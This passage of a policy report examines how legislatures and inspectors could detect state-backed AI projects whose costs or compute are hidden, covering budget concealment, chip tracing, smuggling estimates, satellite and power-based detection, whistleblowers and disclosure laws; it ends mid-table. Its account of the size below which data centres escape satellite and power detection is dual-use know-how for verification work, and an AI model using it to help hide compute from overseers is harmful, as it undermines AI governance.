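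DeepSeek disclosed in its report that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it gave the chip-hours and hourly price so that readers could do the calculation themselves. Commentators repeated the figure without mentioning the exclusions. An official could do the same before a legislature, by accident or on purpose. Legislators should therefore ask what the project would cost someone who started today without its chips, staff or earlier results.

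### How money can be missing from a programme's budget

A programme can also spend money that first appeared elsewhere in the budget. American agencies can move funds from one purpose to another within an account, which officials call reprogramming, or transfer them between accounts if the law allows it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 authorises spending according to a classified schedule of amounts, subject to reprogramming procedures. These movements are legal, and committees may know about them, but someone who reads only the original budget will get the wrong total for the programme.

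AI software often has no budget line of its own. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that the Pentagon buys most of the software its commands use from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training exercises and repairs. Lackey, who works for a company that sells such software, wants Congress to create a separate budget line for it. This would help his company, but it would also make the spending easier to find.

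Contractors can move costs from one year to another. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's AI platform inside secure facilities for US intelligence and defence agencies. Under such an arrangement, a company can buy the hardware and recover the money through fees over several years, so the government's budget shows the fees but not the purchase. An auditor who added the purchase to the fees would count the same chips twice.

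A project's cost can also be split among several agencies, so that each one's share looks small. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026), a White House request to Congress for $87.6 billion in extra money, shows how widely classified spending can be spread. The request includes about $206 million for activities that include classified work at the FBI and the Departments of Energy, the Treasury, Homeland Security and State, and $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" at the Pentagon. The letter does not connect any of this spending to AI, but an auditor would have to question six departments to account for all of it.

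Officials may also simply underestimate what a project will cost. In AI, demand for computing can exceed what was budgeted within a year or two, even if every price in the budget was right.

### The secret request for spy-agency chips

In May 2026 a leak revealed a large, classified AI purchase planned by the US government. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Part of the money was for data centres with enough electricity and liquid cooling for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Congress still had to approve the request, but the administration was already reprogramming $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

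The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years. New models needed more computing than many experts had expected a year or two before, and the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies ran most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, in data centres separate from the commercial ones. Extra money could not immediately add capacity there. The article relies on unnamed current and former officials, and the White House refused to discuss the shortage but did not specifically deny the request.

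At the prices in the worked example, $9 billion would buy between 140,000 and 225,000 H100-equivalents with their buildings. Secure facilities would probably reduce the number, but it would still be enough for a very large training run. The officials said the purpose was instead to test existing commercial models and use them for intelligence work. The same chips can do both, so a cost estimate cannot show which purpose is real. An overseer would need to see the contracts and records of how the agencies used the machines.

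The request for chip money is hard to trace after May. The $87.6 billion request sent to Congress on 24 June included $12.1 billion for classified programmes, which is enough to contain the chip money, but the Office of Management and Budget did not say whether it does. Park (2026), in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, assumed that about $1 billion of the $12.1 billion was for intelligence work related to the war with Iran and that the rest was for other classified purchases and activities. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) found too little detail to tell whether the administration had asked for any of the same money in its budget for 2027. It also noted that several members of the House subcommittee on defence spending reportedly asked for more details at a closed hearing on 1 July.

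Later that month the House narrowly passed a $95 billion package for the war and other priorities, but its prospects in the Senate were uncertain, according to Ynetnews' *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026). The House intelligence committee approved a separate bill for fiscal 2027. That bill would significantly increase funding for access to the most advanced AI models and forbid intelligence agencies to hide financial information from the congressional intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).

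An intelligence authorisation bill sets permitted amounts and rules, but an appropriations act has to supply the money. The amounts in the Senate's version are in a classified schedule, which goes to the appropriations committees and the President (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Senate's main defence spending bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Congress faces its next funding deadline on 11 December (Hindustan Times, *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*, 2026).

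Congress has shown support for more spending on AI, but these documents do not establish that it approved the $9 billion. Members cleared to see the request may know whether it did. The secrecy of the request is not evidence that anyone deceived Congress, because the executive branch had to ask Congress for the money.

### What the published intelligence totals can reveal

The US government publishes two intelligence totals each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other national agencies. Congress gave it $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* puts the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, at $30.9 billion. The government publishes almost nothing else about either program. In *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget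 Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) ruled out any further disclosure except for unclassified funds.

These totals are too large and vary too much from year to year to reveal an AI project. The national programme received $71.7 billion in 2023, $76.5 billion in 2024 and $73.3 billion in 2025, and its total rose by $4.8 billion in 2026. The site in the worked example would cost $1.3 billion to $2.8 billion a year with the cost of its hardware spread over time, which is less than the smallest of these yearly changes, $3.2 billion. Even the full $9 billion, about 12% of the 2026 total, could go unnoticed if the government paid over several years or cut other spending.

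For 2027 the administration has requested $82 billion for the national programme and $50 billion for the military one. The military request is $19 billion, or 62%, above the 2026 appropriation. The increase would pay for several sites like the one in the example, but it could equally pay for satellites or aircraft. Legislators therefore cannot infer an AI programme from it, though they can reasonably ask what it is for.

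The NSA's work on AI shows how much activity the totals can cover. The Washington Sun has reported that the agency spends billions of dollars testing AI models, but the government publishes no figure that would confirm this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It gives no cost for this work.

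At $2 to $3 an hour each, $1 billion would rent between 38,000 and 57,000 H100s for a year, which gives a rough sense of what "billions" could buy. It is also 100 times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing unit. The NSA might be testing on this scale, or the figure might include data centres, hacking research and staff who also do other work. An overseer should ask what the agency counts as testing before treating the number as a sign of something hidden.

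### Chevaline

The cost of Chevaline, the upgrade to Britain's Polaris missile, was underestimated in the ordinary way and also deliberately concealed. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow, and British officials feared that Polaris warheads would no longer get through. Their engineers designed a system that replaced one of each missile's three warheads with a small craft carrying decoys. In 1972 the estimated cost was £175 million.

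Edward Heath's Conservative government took the project forward, and Labour continued it after winning power in 1974. A small group of Labour ministers made the decisions. They had political as well as military reasons for secrecy, because their party's October 1974 manifesto had promised not to move towards a new generation of nuclear weapons. The estimate kept rising, while Parliament approved the defence budget each year without being able to see what the project cost.

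On 24 January 1980 Francis Pym, the defence secretary, told the House of Commons about Chevaline and put its cost at about £1 billion. This was nearly six times the 1972 estimate of £175 million, but British prices had roughly tripled since then. If the government had spent all the money in 1980, inflation would have raised the original estimate to about £540 million. It spent much of the money earlier, when prices were lower, so inflation explains even less of the increase. The rest was real growth in cost, partly because the engineering was harder than the designers had expected.

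Members of Parliament had little chance of noticing Chevaline in the published budget. Spread evenly over eight years, £1 billion is £125 million a year, or about 2% of a British defence budget that had passed £6 billion by 1977. Parliament approved the money as part of the defence estimates, but no entry identified it as Chevaline. Outsiders would also have struggled to estimate the cost, because missile decoys had no market price. The cost of a state AI programme is easier to estimate, because the programme uses many of the same chips and buildings as commercial companies.

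Ministers had good reason to hide how the decoys worked. But Pym disclosed the total cost two years before the system entered service, which suggests that ministers could have told Parliament the cost earlier without revealing the design. The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the secrecy in 1982. The Ministry of Defence then began giving the committee a yearly statement on its largest projects.

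Ministers knew that Chevaline's cost was rising and concealed this from Parliament while they kept asking it for money. The rise in cost was not by itself evidence of deceit.

### When a gap is evidence of concealment

An auditor should first check whether the gap is larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. A stated first-year budget of $5 billion for the site in the worked example would fall inside the range. A budget of $430 million would be far too low for the whole site but about right for one training run, so the auditor should ask which it covers. If officials can produce contracts, transfers and agency accounts that account for the difference, the gap has an innocent explanation, though someone may still need to correct the budget.

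An unexplained gap may have a cause other than a hidden AI programme. In 2026 investigators accused a former senior CIA official of inventing a highly classified programme and taking millions of dollars through it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold allegedly created fake ‘black box’ spy* (2026). If the accusation is true, the secrecy around the supposed programme helped hide a theft. Poor records can also leave honest officials unable to say where money went.

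Innocent gaps are so common that finding one should make an auditor only slightly more suspicious. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that officials are hiding a programme's cost from the legislature, and that 60% of honest large projects show a big gap, compared with 90% of dishonest ones. Finding a gap multiplies the odds of concealment by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 5% to about 7%. Now suppose that officials also give cleared auditors a false account of the spending, which happens in 2% of honest projects, through confusion, and 40% of dishonest ones. This multiplies the odds by a further 20 and raises the probability to about 61%. The calculation treats the two findings as independent, but it shows why officials' answers matter much more than the gap.

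The strongest evidence that officials deliberately hid a programme's cost is a record showing that they knew the larger figure and gave a smaller one to people entitled to the truth. False descriptions on invoices, payments split to stay below a reporting limit and altered accounts would also be strong evidence. A refusal to explain the spending to cleared auditors is weaker evidence, because agencies also resist scrutiny out of habit or rivalry. Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House as the probe into its black budget heats up* (2026) reports that the CIA has resisted even a White House review of its secret budget.

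Classification alone is weak evidence if the legislators who decide on the funding know the true total. Most members of Congress did not know the total when hidden wartime appropriations paid for the Manhattan Project.

A government could still be hiding part of its programme even if its budget matches the estimate. It could leave an entire site out of both the budget and the list of inputs it gives auditors. The estimate would then match the budget because it covered only the chips that officials had declared.

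## Looking for computing that has not been declared

An auditor who suspects that officials have not declared a whole site has to look for the computing itself. A site needs chips, cooling, electricity and staff, all of which leave traces, but smaller sites leave fainter ones. A thorough search that finds nothing can therefore make a very large hidden site unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a small one.

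In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined where each search method stops working. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip used to train most AI models.) They compared eight proposals for international limits on AI and divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as developers learn to build dangerous AI with less computing. If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search only once, when an agreement began.

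Their analysis covers what is technically possible and leaves out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which depend on who is searching. A legislature investigating its own government may be able to order companies to hand over sales and electricity records. A foreign government has to rely on what it can see, buy or learn from spies.

### Chip sales records

Investigators can follow chips from the factory because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assumes that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. International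 inspectors could check samples of the sales records.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

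The ceiling is very high. If each chip counts as about one H100, only two known data centres hold more than a million. The ceiling is also a judgement about how many more chips investigators could trace, since nobody has traced them yet. It covers only chips without a known owner, so it does not apply to a state-backed project inside a well-known company. A company that appears in the records could keep some of its chips in an undeclared building. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

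Public purchasing notices can fill some gaps, even for armed forces. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, analysed several hundred tenders that the Chinese military's procurement network issued over six months of 2025. Reuters could not verify all of them, but its own review of notices and patents found that organisations linked to the military wanted and used Huawei's AI chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking its suppliers for their records.

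Smuggling makes it hard to trace chips from the factory to their owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. American export controls forbid these sales, so the evidence comes mainly from indictments and journalists.

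Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It first added up the publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount a dealer typically sells, added an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, and got 700,000.

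The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%. It based this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders.

The estimate also does not show who has the chips now. Selling them is legal inside China, and private companies buy them, so the Chinese government may know about many chips that the US government does not. But 660,000 H100-equivalents is more than six times the number needed for the 100,000-chip site in the earlier cost example, so sales records alone cannot rule out such a site in China.

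Chips made in China leave fewer records abroad, but factory capacity limits how many can be made. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Adding up a whole country's computing

In April 2026 a headline in The Star, *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, suggested that China had a vast hidden reserve of computing. China's industry ministry had announced that the country's AI computing had reached 1,882 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). According to the article, this was more than 6,000 times the Chinese total on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

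Most of that ratio arises because the ministry counted the low-precision operations that AI uses, while the Top500 tests machines on high-precision arithmetic. Converted to the Top500's standard, the Chinese figure falls to between 120 and 230 exaflops, or roughly 400 to 700 times the total on the list. The rest of the gap exists largely because owners choose whether to enter their machines. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced systems.

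The ratio has also changed since April. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that a Chinese machine called LineShine came first in the November 2026 ranking. The previous leader ran at about 1.8 exaflops. Adding one machine of that speed to China's listed total would cut the ratio from 6,000 to below 1,000 without any change in China's real computing capacity.

The ministry's figure is in any case a disclosure. It equals about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, assuming 10^15 operations a second for each H100. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a similar total for the end of 2025. Legal purchases from foreign companies are the easiest part to count, because the sellers publish their accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts them at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents.

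ChinaTalk also estimated China's total from demand. It calculated that the country needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users and train its models. It then assumed, partly from conversations with people in the field, that the whole stock of chips was busy only 20% of the time, which gives a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 40% instead would give 1.4 million, so the estimate is very rough.

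A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 4% to 5% of China's total AI computing capacity. Estimates of that total differ by far more than this, so they can set an upper limit on the size of a hidden programme but cannot show whether one exists.

### Satellite images of cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. Large sites release it through equipment that satellites can photograph. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten expect this equipment to differ at smaller sites.

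| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same machines |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings have it |

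Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A small building with many towers is therefore worth investigating. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

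Four sites are too few to show where detection becomes impossible. Even a program that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. None of the four was close to 10 megawatts, so the study provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate comes from a single analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better tools. The estimate also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site.

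Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding one in a country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied much larger sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, but still concluded that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The buildings vary and can look like other industrial sites, and some of Amazon's designs may not show clear cooling equipment. Automated searching was still mostly an idea. The word "reliably" in Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion therefore fits an analyst checking a list of suspicious places better than one searching an entire country.

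Images are very useful once analysts know where to look. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes how Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Analysts counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and used that to calculate the site's electrical power. They compared this power estimate with the capacity of a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

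Images also showed when each building began operating. Fan blades turning as a satellite takes a picture leave coloured smears, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. By 18 August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for the computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Another Chinese site is larger, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*). Because Huawei had announced the Horinger site and construction began with an official ceremony, it is a good test of how well outsiders can measure a known site, but not of whether they could find a secret one.

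The measurement is rough even for a known site. The same method estimated the power of Colossus, an xAI data centre in Memphis, at between 200 and 500 megawatts, when the published figure was 300. Photographs are more useful for contradicting specific statements. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35.

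In 2021 private researchers used commercial satellite images to find fields of missile silos that China had not announced. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* points out that private organisations could then decide when to tell the public. The silos were much easier to recognise than an industrial building among others, because they were laid out in a regular grid across empty desert.

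Public tracking of data centres has grown quickly. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). It now covers 99 sites, and the five largest hold about 4.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that they could still miss sites without news reports, rumours or database entries, and that many sites under 100 megawatts might add up to a lot of computing. They may also not know who is using a site, even if they have measured it perfectly. A secret project could rent space in a well-known data centre, and investigators would then need checks inside the declared site.

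### Power use

Investigators can also look at how much electricity a site uses and when. Most shops and offices use much less at night, while a busy AI site uses nearly the same amount around the clock. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city, and the power lines that serve it are visible in satellite images. The draft treaty notes that governments usually consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence, so they may be more willing to share it with inspectors.

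AI data centres draw a steady load, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 labelled data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspector could visit every labelled data centre above 10 megawatts, but a search that went down to 0.1 megawatts would also have to include millions of ordinary businesses.

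The method works best for a government or legislature that can get utilities' records. A foreign state seldom can, and the records cover only the power that utilities supply.

Undeclared sites are also becoming harder to detect because newer chips use less power for the same computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a new 10-megawatt site would do about 2.6 times as much computing as a 10-megawatt site built two years earlier. Chinese chips are less efficient. At Horinger's ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts for the computers alone, so a site using Huawei chips is easier to notice than one doing the same computing with smuggled Nvidia chips.

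A site too small to notice can still train a capable model. The DeepSeek-V3 training run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish it in about 95 days while drawing roughly one megawatt. The developer would need more computing for experiments, and leading models now take far more than DeepSeek-V3 did. Still, some proposed rules apply to much smaller clusters. The draft treaty would monitor clusters above 16 H100s, a threshold about 1/600 the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect.

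Two other technical methods help mainly with a site that investigators already suspect. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals. They may be the best way to study an underground building, but someone has to place them nearby. Agencies can also monitor a site's communications, though most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

### People who know about the project

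Staff can explain what a project is for, which a picture of a cooling tower cannot show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on certain AI research. Eight are meant for covert projects, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first. An agreement could give whistleblowers secure channels, rewards and asylum for their families.

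Intelligence agencies could watch organisations that already have the necessary skills, looking for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Finding a project that nobody suspects would be harder. Scher compares this task with past searches for secret weapons programmes and thinks AI research is harder to detect, because it needs relatively few chips and nothing else that is physically conspicuous.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors to do at the facilities they visit. They could search offices and computers with a warrant from an international judge. They might find a lot, because researchers keep notes of their ideas and experiments. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for an illegal project, or as customers who want to rent chips for one.

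The two remaining measures are weaker. World leaders could announce that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even for people acting under orders. This might discourage people from joining but would not find undeclared computing. Lie detectors could provide leads, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

Many of these measures assume that the research is illegal and that the authorities want to stop it. In a state's own secret programme, the police and the project answer to the same government. Scher therefore wants international bodies to handle warrants and inspections. Without an international agreement to allow this, outsiders must rely mainly on whistleblowers, spies and public information.

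Intelligence agencies can also look for researchers who have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, and told Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people at most have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an agency could follow a large share of them through their papers, conference talks and employers. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used published papers in this way and found that Chinese scientists were actively researching general AI, with the greatest concentration around Beijing.

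When scientists stopped publishing in 1942, it was a clearer sign of a secret programme than it would be now, because many AI researchers stop publishing when they join a company that protects its methods. It means little if one researcher stops, but it would be more worrying if a dozen specialists in training very large models left different employers in the same year and none announced a new job.

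The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the project. Suppose, as an illustration, that each member of staff has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 63% with 500 staff and about 10% with 50. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

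Small experiments are practically invisible to all these methods. About half of the technical innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, according to research that Scher cites. But many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, so a project trying to reach the frontier would eventually need much more computing and become easier to find.

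### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden site by an amount that can be calculated. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the site exists, satellite images would reveal it 60% of the time, human sources 50% and sales records 40%.

If the methods work independently, a real site would escape all three with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. Now imagine 1,000 states like this one. On average 50 have a hidden site, and 6 of those sites escape all three methods. The other 950 states have nothing to find. So among the 956 states where the search finds nothing, 6 have a hidden site, and the probability has fallen from 5% to about 0.6%. (This assumes that the search raises no false alarms.)

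In practice, the methods often miss the same sites. In the worst case, satellites would have found everything the other two methods could find, so the extra searches add no information. Twenty of the 50 hidden sites would then escape, and the probability would be about 2%, more than three times as high.

A more realistic case lies in between. Say half of all hidden sites are conspicuous, and the three methods would find them 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The other half are obscure, and the methods would find them 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The averages are still 60%, 50% and 40%, but the probability that a hidden site exists after an empty search is about 1.3%. Nearly all the sites missed by all three methods are obscure, so repeating the same search would achieve little.

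There are good reasons to expect this kind of overlap. Epoch AI's analysts use news, rumours and databases to decide where to point the satellites, so a site that has left no public record may escape both the document search and the images. Images and electricity records both give weaker signals when a site uses less power, so a small site is likely to escape both, even though the two methods use different evidence and Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent.

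The answer also depends on the size of the site. For one with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the three methods might succeed only 10%, 20% and 5% of the time. If all three found nothing, the probability that such a site exists would fall only from 5% to 3.5%. Analysts who report that a search found nothing should therefore say what size of site it could have detected. They should also write down the detection rates before searching, when they are less tempted to adjust them to suit the result.

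Koopmanschap and Barten give no firm assurance that a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents would be detected if a state deliberately hid it. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out that a state could do so. They consider the effect of deliberate hiding very uncertain and understudied.

### The claim about Beijing Military City

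China is building a very large military complex in south-west Beijing. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it might house a secret AGI programme. He argues that the complex would suit a huge data centre. According to Financial Times reporting that he cites, it covers about 1,500 acres, has a lake nearby that could provide cooling, and shows signs of underground construction. Its military purpose would also explain the heavy security.

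Webster says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the complex, and calls the review behind this statement preliminary and non-specialist. Webster thinks the complex probably serves as a protected command centre, and presents the AGI programme as a possible additional or even main use.

The first step is to choose a starting probability for this particular place. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that China has a hidden site of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing Military City is only one of many places that could hold it. Even with a generous one-in-ten chance that it is the location if the site exists, the starting probability would be 0.5%.

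The features that Webster lists barely change this. A military command centre would also be large, heavily guarded and partly underground, so an analyst would expect these features whether or not the complex contained any AI chips. The size comparison is also misleading. Webster contrasts the complex with a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the floor space Meta announced for the buildings, and the land covers about 2,250 acres.

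The lack of evidence lowers the probability slightly, from 0.5% to 0.4% if a quick look by a non-specialist would spot such a site 20% of the time. A proper search would be more informative, although underground construction would make satellite images less useful. If images had only a 20% chance of revealing the site, and human sources and sales records had the same detection rates as in the earlier example, the probability would be about 0.1% after all three found nothing.

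Webster adds that a Chinese government committed to such a programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is a fair reason to assume lower detection rates, but it does not support the claim, because the evidence would also be missing if there were no programme.

Some discoveries could greatly raise the probability. With Huawei's chips, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need more than 200 megawatts, probably far more than a command centre uses. Investigators could look for a substation or power lines of that capacity, cooling equipment on the same scale, deliveries of AI servers, or specialists in large training runs who have moved to work there. Webster reports none of these.

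## Writing disclosure duties that reach state-backed projects

A search can miss a hidden site, so a legislature may also want to require owners to report their projects. Legislators wrote most current AI disclosure laws for companies that sell models to the public. Those laws usually exclude military and national security work, and several are designed for developers with customers and revenue, which a state project may not have.

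### Whom the present rules reach

The European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, so a ministry that builds a model for hospitals or tax offices must obey it. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation does the work, so a contractor or subsidised company gets the same exclusion as a ministry. If a company sells a model to both an army and the public, the Act applies because the use is no longer exclusively military. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP. A model used only inside a defence ministry requires no notice, whatever its size.

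The Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles directly or take other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They must still respect international law in those activities, but they do not have to disclose that the activities exist.

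California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A subsidised company has the same duties as any other, and so does a contractor, except where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract. SB 53 does not bind federal departments, because under the US Constitution a state cannot regulate the federal government without its consent. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

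American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. White House guidance from 2025 exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing their individual uses, and does not cover national security systems. Even civilian entries, which describe uses such as sorting benefit claims, need not give the model's cost or training compute.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers much of what the inventories leave out. It allows national security agencies to develop AI themselves where commercial products are unsuitable. It also orders a classified annex and a governance policy with reporting requirements, both due by 3 September 2026, but gives neither Congress nor the public a right to see the reports. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some uses and required extra scrutiny of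 others, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 information that another law keeps secret, Exemption 4 confidential business information, and Exemption 5 privileged internal discussions. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, so a request about a concealed programme may reveal nothing. FOIA does not cover most files held by contractors and subsidised companies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a federally funded research group's data were not agency records because no agency had obtained them.

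Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must notify one another of subsidies to particular companies or industries, giving the form, amount, purpose and duration. A state's spending on its own laboratory is not a subsidy. A contract with a company can be a subsidy if the state pays too much, though lawyers dispute how far the rules cover purchases of services. In 2012 WTO judges treated NASA's research contracts with Boeing as financial contributions, one of the elements of a subsidy. A grant to an AI company would usually count as a subsidy, but the rules mainly concern trade in goods, and many governments file their notices late or not at all. A government might also invoke the WTO exception for essential security interests. Even a complete notice would show how much money a company received, but not what its models could do.

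| Rule | Ministry | Contractor | Subsidised company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Civilian work only | Civilian or mixed work only | Yes, once it offers a model in the EU, unless the use is exclusively military or for national security |
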